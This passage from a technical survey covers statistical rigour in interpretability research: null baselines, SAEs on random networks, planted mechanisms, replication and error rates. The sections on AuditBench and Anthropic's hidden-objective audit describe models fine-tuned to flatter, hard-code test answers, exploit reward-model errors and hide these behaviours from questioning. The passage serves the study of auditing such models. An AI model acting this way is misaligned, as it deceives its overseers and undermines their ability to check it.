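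Impact matching needs a different measure from the one under test. If a team steers a model towards politeness and then strengthens a random direction until it changes politeness just as much, the specific effect will be zero by construction. *How Far Can You Steer?* avoids this by matching the disturbance on unrelated prompts, which succeeded for 94.7% of the attempted nulls. Matching impact may also require a very long random direction, which can take the activation far outside its natural range.

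### The number of null draws

Each random or scrambled null is one draw from many, and a handful of draws cannot show what is normal. Zhou calculates the probability of a null at least as strong as the real effect as

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of draws and $k$ is how many of them matched or beat the real effect. With 20 draws the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, and Zhou's neuron knockout reached it against all four nulls. With the five random directions that Zhou tried at a stronger dose on the building task, it could not go below 0.167, although the real effect was nearly six times the largest null. The three seeds in the false-hint study would give 0.25 at best. Resampling the questions, as that study does, measures how much the result varies between questions but not how much it varies between nulls.

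More null draws help only if the pass rule is sensible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* trained probes to detect the edits, then refitted them on scrambled labels to get null scores. Its pass rule required the largest null score to stay within 0.1 of chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of five null scores was 0.125 from chance and the largest of 200 was 0.229, so a better estimate of the null made the rule harder to pass. The paper reports the failed check, but compares the real probe with the null's 95th percentile instead. The real probe scored 0.458 above chance, compared with 0.125 for the percentile.

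## Testing the methods on networks where the answer is known

Matched nulls test a single result, but they don't measure how often a method finds mechanisms that don't exist or misses ones that do. To measure those error rates, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that a method reports there is a false alarm. Researchers can test for misses by building a mechanism into a network and checking whether the method finds it.

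### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by two kinds of score. Reconstruction scores measure how closely the SAE's features add up to the original activations. Auto-interpretability scores measure how well a short description predicts when a feature fires. A language model writes the description from texts that activate the feature, then uses it to pick out other places where the feature fires.

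Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
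- a similar copy that kept the trained matrices for turning tokens into vectors and vectors into logits;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh noise instead of each token's embedding, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

They then scored 100 randomly chosen features per SAE. In Pythia-6.9B, the auto-interpretability curves of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction scores showed a broadly similar pattern. The randomised versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, so these scores are worst at distinguishing trained from random networks in the larger models. Auto-interpretability scores were also similar for a bad SAE and the standard one on Pythia-1B, even though the bad SAE had a very small dictionary and reconstructed activations much worse.

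Examples of the features suggest why. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. In a re-randomised copy, another fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such features are easy to predict, but a network can have them without learning anything, because the same token always enters as the same vector.

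Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation on its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised ones it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. High entropy alone proves little, since the noise control had it too. But in Pythia-6.9B, only the trained version had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. An auditor can check a single feature for this combination, which is more useful than an average over the whole dictionary.

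### What random weights preserve

A defender of SAEs can reply that a random network still contains structure, because its input does. Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves. Suppose the input vector $x$ is a sum of a few features from a long list, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions, $z$ is mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

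$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The same few features are active, but along new directions, and an SAE can still find them. On this view, the SAE describes the random network correctly, so its good score on that network is no reason to doubt the features it finds in a trained one. Random layers may also create some of this structure. In a toy experiment, an untrained MLP's outputs were almost as easy to describe with a few features when its inputs were plain Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

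The reply defends the features well, but a high score isn't evidence of a learned mechanism if a random network can get the same score. How well a random network can score depends on the data. Earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way word meanings are.

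The kind of randomisation also matters. Randomised copies whose weights had the same means and variances as the trained models' weights resembled those models more than the untrained checkpoints did, possibly because weights change in size during training. An auditor who used only the untrained checkpoint could mistake a difference in weight size for evidence of learning.

### Dictionaries with random parts

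Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. They also gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, two numbers that nobody knows for a real model.

When all the directions were equally common, an SAE design called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in language models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct activations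 fairly well using directions that mostly don't match the true ones.

For real activations, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues built three SAEs with restricted training. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds. The frozen-decoder version keeps its random starting directions throughout training. The soft-frozen version lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. The frozen-encoder version keeps its random encoder weights and learns only thresholds and decoder directions.

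The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| Version | Variance explained | Concept prediction from one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Initializing the frozen decoder with directions matched to the activation covariance raised its first two scores to 0.570 and 0.692. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on auto-interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

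The paper's abstract says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, but this relies on picking the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does equally well on all of them. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on concept prediction and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds per version, the other comparisons don't show that the versions perform equally well.

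The causal-editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of 0.5, roughly what an edit that does nothing would score. The test moves feature values from one city to another, say from Tokyo to Paris, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and about 1 on the second. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above the baseline, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.06. At layer 19, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as an edit with no effect.

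The soft-frozen version is the strongest baseline but the least random. A vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a learned component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$. A random vector starts out nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but training could raise the cosine similarity to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these vectors have practically no chance of aligning closely with a given feature. That is correct for their threshold of 0.8, but partial alignment may be enough for the tests. The causal-editing score fell to 0.681 when the minimum similarity to the starting direction was raised to 0.95, and to 0.562 when the directions were fixed, which suggests that the learned part contributes.

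Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs as such. Adding the baselines to an audit takes little compute, since each took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card. If a claim rests on an SAE's score, the auditor can report how far that score exceeds each baseline's.

### Alignment maps that fit any network

Unlike finding features with an SAE, causal abstraction requires a starting hypothesis, which is an algorithm that the network is supposed to carry out. The researcher chooses an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, then swaps a variable's value between two inputs in both the network and the algorithm and checks whether the two produce the same output. Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

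The map in DAS is a rotation, so it can only find variables that the network stores along directions. A more flexible map could find variables stored in other ways, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a perfect alignment always exists if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

As a rough illustration, suppose 100 inputs produce 100 different activations. A flexible enough map can label each activation with the values that the algorithm's variables have for that input, whether or not the network computes them. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into an activation, which can be one that happens to give the required output.

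This also works in practice. The paper's non-linear maps reached more than 80% accuracy on randomly initialised models and were near-perfect for random Pythia models on IOI. A random Pythia model has learned no English, so the solution must come from the fitted map.

Restricting the map to rotations assumes the answer to an open question about how networks store variables, but lifting the restriction makes the test nearly impossible to fail. An auditor can reduce the problem by fitting the same kind of map, on the same amount of data, to a randomised copy of the network and reporting both scores. This resembles Hewitt and Liang's selectivity for probes. Reporting accuracy on unedited inputs also helps, because if a network fails the task by itself but scores nearly 100% after swaps, the map is probably performing the task instead of the network.

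### Compiled and semi-synthetic networks

Random networks can reveal false alarms but not misses. To measure misses, researchers need a network with a mechanism that they put there themselves.

The most direct way to get a network whose workings are known is to write a program and compute weights that carry it out, without any training. Tracr, a compiler that appeared in 2023, does this for small transformers. For example, a program might report the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One coordinate of the residual stream holds 1 at each x and 0 elsewhere. A single attention head averages that coordinate with equal weight over every position up to the current one. For the input "x a x x", the results are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The programmer knows which head does the averaging and where its result goes, so they can check exactly whether a method's answer is right.

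Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, however. Each variable has its own coordinates, and no other task uses the same space. Semi-synthetic models, such as those in the 2024 InterpBench collection, are a compromise. Researchers use gradient descent to train a small transformer to respond to activation swaps at chosen components as a given algorithm would, and penalise it if other components affect the output. The weights look more natural, and the circuit is still known. But because this training uses the same kind of swap as activation patching, it may favour patching over methods that work differently. Liu and Chen's planted pathways similarly provide a known answer for testing detectors of invalid interventions.

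MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, lets researchers compare methods for finding circuits, and methods for finding variables, on shared tasks. It mainly uses ordinary language models, whose full mechanisms nobody knows. It therefore scores a proposed circuit by how well the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, and a proposed variable by whether swapping it has the predicted effect. A high score shows that a method's answers do well in intervention tests, but not that they match the true mechanism, since these tests can have the same faults as any other intervention.

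### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

Other researchers plant a behaviour instead of a circuit and test whether an investigator can find it. These experiments are alignment audits, but they calibrate many of the same tools.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or criticising proposed AI regulation. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it, making 56 models in all. One of these methods, KTO, explicitly penalises confessions, and the models trained with it were less likely to admit their behaviours.

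The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target model, used one extra tool and ended with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools needed no access to the target's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's replies. The most effective one, which has the target continue raw text without any chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

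White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped on some models. On document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with KTO training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit overall but could help a lot in particular cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 after seeing SAE features related to AI governance. The best black-box tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model.

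The comparison doesn't show that internal access is less useful in general. The SAE tool returned features from 50 fixed prompts, while the best black-box tools generated up to 100 new prompts at a time and accepted hints from the agent. The SAEs also came from the original Llama, not from the fine-tuned copies. And the agent often failed to use good evidence, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, on a model that cheats by hard-coding answers to software tests, the SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic coding questions.

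The success rate counts hits and does not penalise the agent for its nine other guesses. The benchmark could also measure false alarms. Each behaviour is present in 4 of the 56 models, so a guess of "flattery" on any of the other 52 is wrong unless Llama already tended to flatter. One tool, which steered the models towards honesty, often made them admit to misalignment they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate dropped to 22.3%.

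### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a blind test with human investigators. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to give answers that, according to its training data, reward models would score highly. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and confirmed that it also exploited the other five. Without that check, nobody could be sure that the model had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits.

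Four teams who knew nothing of this then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | Outcome | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, training data, SAEs | found the invented documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights, training data, SAEs | found the invented documents | 31 |
| 3 | weights and training data, no SAEs | found the invented documents | 10 |
| 4 | chat access only | failed | more than 70 |

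Access to the training data could explain the results in the table as well as access to the model's internals. All three successful teams solved the problem by finding the documents, which made up 0.01% of the data, and Team 3 used the weights only to run the model. No team had the weights without the data, so the game can't separate the effects of the two. Marks and colleagues add that a simple search by meaning could have replaced the SAE in the fastest solution, although they found other uses of SAEs that beat such a search.

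The teams in the game pursued several false leads, including a search for secret messages in the atomic numbers that the model tended to add to its answers. The game had only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so we can't tell how often a team would have reported a hidden objective in a normal model.

### Published circuits as an answer key

Researchers can test an AI agent that interprets circuits by checking whether it reaches the same conclusions as published work. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this for six circuit analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), including an 18-head version of Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of components, ran experiments on each and described its role. GPT-5 then matched these descriptions to the published ones.

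The agent seemed competitive, but so did a version that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments. This may be partly because Claude had already memorised some of the answers. When asked about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads by number, including all three Name Movers. A reader of the results would probably not have noticed this prior knowledge, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and most of its descriptions avoided the paper's vocabulary.

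Haklay and colleagues then mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the results were shuffled. The drop shows that the agent used the evidence. Its steady performance below that level could mean that it relied on memory, or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

The published answers are also open to question. One study labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but on 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label may still suit the IOI prompts, but an agent that reasonably questioned it would lose marks.

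Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative measure that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The measure treats the size of that change as the distance between the heads, then scores how well a grouping puts close heads together, from −1 to 1. On five tasks, random groupings scored −0.28 to −0.18 and the experts' published groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21. This supports most of the published groupings, though the one at 0.02 is barely coherent by this measure. The measure doesn't test whether a group's description is right, because heads that do the same job are close even if everyone misunderstands the job.

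### Hits, false alarms and trust in a verdict

To illustrate how these error rates affect a verdict, suppose a team builds 40 networks with a certain mechanism and 40 without it. Its method reports the mechanism in 32 of the networks that have it and 8 of those that don't, so the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. The team then applies the method to 1,000 claims about ordinary models, and 100 of those claims are true.

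| False-alarm rate | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 7.2% | 80 | 65 | 55% |
| 2% | 80 | 18 | 82% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are true, and the method detects 80% of real mechanisms with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Then 80 true claims and 180 false ones pass, so most claims that pass are false. If half the claims had been true, 80% of the passes would be correct. A failed test is more informative here than a passed one, because only 20 of the 740 claims that fail are true.

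The middle row shows the limits of a small calibration. Even if the method had raised no false alarms in the 40 networks without the mechanism, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7.2%, because a method with that rate would raise none in 40 networks about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 2%, the team would need about 150 such networks with no false alarms.

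The team also has to calibrate the whole procedure. If the audit picks the best of 40 sites before testing, the calibration must do the same on every network, or it will underestimate the false-alarm rate. Besides random networks, the controls need to include trained networks that solve the same task in another way or have a different planted behaviour. These are a harder test, because a method might easily tell a random network from a trained one and still attribute the wrong mechanism to a trained network.

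### From planted mechanisms to natural ones

These rates apply to an ordinary model only if its mechanisms are about as easy to find as the planted ones, which there is good reason to doubt. A planted circuit usually performs one task and has clear boundaries, but heads in a naturally trained model can serve several tasks and take over from each other, as the backups for the Name Movers do. Fine-tuning may also leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that it changes a small, interpretable subset of a model's representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges during general training might be more diffuse. In Anthropic's game, the training data contained explicit statements of the key facts.

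Performance can change a lot even between two ways of planting the same behaviour. Averaged over tools, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, and in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO. TopK's recovery on artificial data fell from near-perfect to 43% when the features varied in frequency. On Gemma's activations, its frozen versions were again competitive with the fully trained one.

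Planted mechanisms are sometimes harder to find than natural ones, because the network may have been trained to conceal them, and most ordinary models have had no such training. A method that fails on a planted mechanism may therefore still work on a natural one, though failure is hard to excuse on a compiled network where one head performs the whole task. To get the most relevant error rates, auditors can plant mechanisms in a copy of the model under audit, using more than one training method, and report the rates for each separately. An average would hide cases where the audit method works only on mechanisms planted by one of the training methods.

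## Repeating the result and counting how many trials a claim needs

Calibration on known networks measures how often a method goes wrong, but not whether a particular result would come out the same if somebody repeated the experiment. This table lists several ways to repeat it, each of which changes one thing and so supports a different claim.

| What changes | What a matching result supports |
|---|---|
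| nothing: same code, same data | the code really produces the reported number |
| the prompts, drawn afresh from the same source | the claim holds for this kind of prompt |
| the method's random seed, such as the seed for training an SAE | the finding doesn't depend on a lucky draw |
| the code, which somebody else rewrites from the description | no bug peculiar to one program produced the result |
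| the model, retrained from a new random start | the claim holds for this architecture and training recipe |
| the model family | the claim holds for language models more widely |

Testing a result only on new prompts gives no evidence about whether it holds in a second copy of the model, but a claim about GPT-2 small alone doesn't need the last two rows. Some results fail even on new prompts. The "keys" feature, for example, ranked first in only one of five prompt samples.

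### When a failure in another model counts

If an auditor retrains GPT-2 small and finds that head 9.9, a Name Mover in the original, does something else in the retrained model, that isn't evidence against the original claim. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another:

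- functional: some head does the same job;
- positional: it sits at about the same depth;
- developmental: it appears after about the same amount of training;
- relational: it works with the same kinds of other components;
- configurational: it occupies a similar region of the space of weights.

A failure in another model counts against a claim only if the claim covers that model and asserts the correspondence that failed. The claim register should therefore state which models each claim covers and which correspondence it asserts.

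Trott tried the framework on "1-back" heads, which attend to the previous token, in nine separately trained copies of each of four Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters). At 16 points in training, Trott ran ten stories through every copy and measured each head's average attention to the previous token. In all four sizes, strong 1-back heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in larger models. The heads' positions varied more than their timing, especially between sizes. Finding a 1-back head in an unexpected layer would therefore be evidence against a claim about where these heads occur, but not against a claim about when they develop. Trott measured only the heads' attention patterns, which is necessary but not sufficient for showing that they do the same job.

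In the intervention study *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five Stanford models of the same size and design, which differ from one another only in the random seed used in training. They used pairs of IOI sentences that differ in the repeated name and so have different answers. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token of one sentence (the base) with those from the other (the donor). The swap succeeds if the model then gives the donor's answer a higher probability than the base's.

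In each of the five seed models, exactly one pair of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time:

| Model | Smallest set above 90% | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% |
| Seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% |
| Seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% |
| Seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% |
| Seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% |
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% |

The head numbers differ between seeds, but the layers are nearly the same, with one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. OpenAI's model needs three heads. This is evidence against the claim that two heads suffice in any network of this architecture, but not against the narrower claim that two suffice in models trained with the recipe the five seed models share.

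The second model offers a fair test only if it shows the behaviour, which is why Zavattari and colleagues excluded eight of thirteen families from the over-asking study. The intervention must also suit the new model, because a strength that works in one network may be far too weak or too strong in another.

### Steering that depends on the layer and the strength

In 2024, Anthropic reported that SAE features could steer Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers fixed a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum activation, the model's advice on getting to the grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Outsiders can't rerun this experiment because they don't have the model's weights. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried the closest available experiment, using public SAEs for Llama 3.1.

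They reproduced basic feature extraction and steering, but the steering was fragile, and whether it worked depended on the layer, strength and context. They also found it hard to distinguish features with similar themes. They treat their results as indicative of Anthropic's work, assuming that models with similar tasks, data and architectures develop similar features.

Under Trott's framework, this replication can't refute the report about one feature in Claude, because it used a different model and SAE. It does count against a general claim that SAE features provide reliable control. "Features can steer models" is true if a few features work at some strength, but a safety application needs a given feature to work at a strength chosen in advance. An auditor can test for this by registering the layer and strength beforehand, or by reporting the success rate for every combination tried instead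 of only the best.

### Intervals and the unit of resampling

Even a sound result changes a little on new prompts. A bootstrap interval estimates how much, using only the prompts at hand. To compare a real intervention with a null on the same questions, the steps are:

1. For each question, subtract the null's effect from the real effect.
2. From the $n$ questions, draw $n$ at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and average their differences.
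3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

This is a paired bootstrap, because each question supplies both measurements. Pairing can greatly reduce the standard error of the difference between the two effects. In an invented example, the real effect exceeds the null effect by 0.03 on average over 200 questions, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.30 across questions. With a separate set of 200 questions for each intervention, the standard error would be $0.30\sqrt{2/200} = 0.03$, as large as the difference. With the same questions for both interventions and a correlation of 0.9 between the effects, it falls to $0.30\sqrt{2(1-0.9)/200} \approx 0.0095$.

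Whether an interval excludes zero can also depend on how it is computed. Asiaee compared two ways of shrinking a small image classifier, using the same inputs and interventions for both. One of the smaller networks disagreed with the original 3.3 percentage points less often than the other. An interval based only on the number of trials and the range of the scores had a margin of 6.7 points, so it included zero. A "betting" interval, which narrows when the scores vary little, had a margin of 1.6 points and excluded zero. Both intervals are anytime-valid, unlike an ordinary bootstrap interval.

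The unit of resampling should be whatever a repeat of the experiment would draw anew. In activation patching, that unit is the pair of clean and corrupted prompts. If the team resampled the two prompts separately, it would match a clean prompt with a corrupted version of a different sentence. Similarly, if each question is run with several seeds or paraphrases, all its versions should be resampled together.

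Ignoring this makes the interval too narrow. Take 20 scenarios with ten paraphrases each. If the correlation between paraphrases of a scenario is $\rho$, the variance of the overall average is larger than for 200 independent prompts by a factor of

$$1 + (10-1)\rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, this is 3.7, so the correct interval is about 1.9 times as wide. If all ten paraphrases gave the same result every time, there would effectively be only 20 observations.

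When a claim extends to new templates, each template counts as one trial. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's IOI sentences came from only four templates, which allow just 35 different resamples. With so few, it's better to report the result for each template and limit the claim to those four.

### Circuits found on resampled prompts

If the team used the same prompts to find a circuit and to score it, resampling only the scores misses the variation in the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore repeated the entire search on 100 resampled sets of prompts. They studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges (connections between two components) that the circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either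 circuit. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share ten have an index of 10/30, or 0.33.

The circuits varied a lot, which Méloux and colleagues attribute partly to differences in the edges' effects between inputs. They computed the exact effect of every edge for every input on IOI in GPT-2 small and found that it varied widely from input to input. The faster gradient-based estimates that most circuit searches use added noise, and the final step of choosing which edges to keep could turn small differences in scores into large differences in structure.

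An effect that varies between inputs can still have a stable average, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. The instability therefore matters most for edges near the cutoff, which are included in the circuit in some resamples and not in others. Listing how often each component appears across the resamples would show which parts of a circuit are stable. For example, two heads might appear in nearly every resample even if the full list of edges never repeats.

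Méloux and colleagues also varied the settings of the method, such as whether to patch with averages or with corrupted prompts, and again got different circuits. They rightly keep this separate from sampling variance, because the two kinds of patching measure different effects. Two circuits can therefore differ without either being a bad estimate, and using more prompts would not remove the difference.

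Another approach is to take a finished circuit and test it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
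- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change its score more than removing a random edge from an inflated version of the circuit.

A circuit fails the independence test if it leaves out backup heads that take over after a knockout, as some do for the Name Movers. The rest of the model then still carries information about the task.

The minimality test has the opposite bias. Its null hypothesis is that the edge matters, so the test removes an edge only if the data show that it doesn't. With few prompts, a useless edge can easily stay in. An auditor should check how many prompts the test would need to detect a useless edge.

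### Correcting for many tests

A team that tests many sites or edges can divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests, as in the example of the 40 sites. This is the Bonferroni correction. A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

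$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts that finding and all those before it. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.006, 0.013, 0.019, 0.04 and five values above 0.1. At 5%, Bonferroni accepts only results below 0.005, which leaves one. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four, because 0.019 is below $4/10 \times 0.05 = 0.020$.

The milder procedure suits a search for candidates that the team will test again. Its usual guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related in a certain way, while Bonferroni needs no such condition. Bonferroni is safer for an audit's final verdicts, where one false claim could do harm. With either procedure, $m$ must include every test the team ran, even those it dropped.

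Correcting for multiple tests can make an audit less strict. In the minimality test, a false positive means discarding an edge that matters. Correcting for 50 edges makes it harder to discard any of them, so the circuit is more likely to pass.

### How reliable are the benchmarks for sparse autoencoders?

Even a well-designed comparison fails if the measure is mostly noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the measures in SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the scores of two SAEs, each evaluated once, must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

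| Measure | What it tests | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | whether five features can classify texts (113 datasets) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | the same with one feature (5 datasets) | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | whether changing features changes a chosen fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, top 500 | whether ablating features removes a misleading cue from a biased probe | 0.351 | 0.086 |
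| TPP, top 50 | whether ablating a class's features harms only that class's probe | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last measure, a second SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as this one before a single comparison meant anything.

Low noise of this kind shows only that the evaluation repeats well on the same SAE. Chanin therefore also trained four variants of one SAE design, with three training seeds each. The differences between variants clearly exceeded the training noise on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On nine measures, a different variant scored best with each seed, so somebody who trained each variant once could easily report a winner that the next seed would overturn. If the scores were pure noise, three seeds would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time.

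A measure may fail to rank the variants simply because they are about equally good. A more serious problem with SCR and TPP is that both scores fell as training went on when 500 features were ablated. On artificial data with known features, SCR at large settings was also negatively correlated with how well the SAE had recovered those features. Chanin recommends against using either measure to evaluate SAEs. The most reliable alternative was sae-probes, though it also separated variants of the same design poorly.

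An audit that claims one SAE design is better than another therefore needs several training seeds per design and several evaluation runs. Repeating only the evaluation would give a precise comparison of just two particular SAEs.

### Information distance and the cost of a claim

Once the team has settled the measure and the sampling, it can work out how many trials the claim needs, using a quantity that He and colleagues call the information distance, $D^*$. This is the average evidence that each trial provides against the claim's closest rival, if the experimenter divides the trials between the available experiments in the best way. The closest rival is the mechanism that is hardest to tell apart from the real one, among all those that would make the claim false. Evidence is measured in nats, and three nats correspond to odds of about 20 to 1.

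In symbols, let $\theta$ be the real mechanism, $\theta'$ a mechanism that falsifies the claim, and $w_a$ the share of trials spent on experiment $a$. Then

$$D^* = \max_w \,\inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right),$$

where $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the outcomes of $a$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per trial for one set of probabilities over another when the first is correct.

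A certificate is a rule that can stop the experiment at any time and assert the claim, but does so with probability at most $\alpha$ if the claim is false. If a true and a false mechanism give identical data, $D^*$ is zero and no number of trials can provide a useful certificate. For example, He and colleagues built a recurrent and a feed-forward network with identical outputs at a certain delay, so trials that compare only input and output at that delay can't separate them. Recording one internal unit separated them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

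If $D^*$ is positive, any certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the numerator is about 3.0, so a distance of 0.01 nats per trial means about 300 trials.

For the claim that swapping a given set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, the closest rival is a set that succeeds exactly 90% of the time. With a true success rate $\mu$ and a threshold $\tau$, the distance is

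$$D^* = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}.$$

| True success rate | Distance above 90% | Fewest trials on average |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8 points | about 58 |
| 94% | 4 points | about 290 |
| 91% | 1 point | about 5,200 |
| 90.5% | half a point | about 21,000 |

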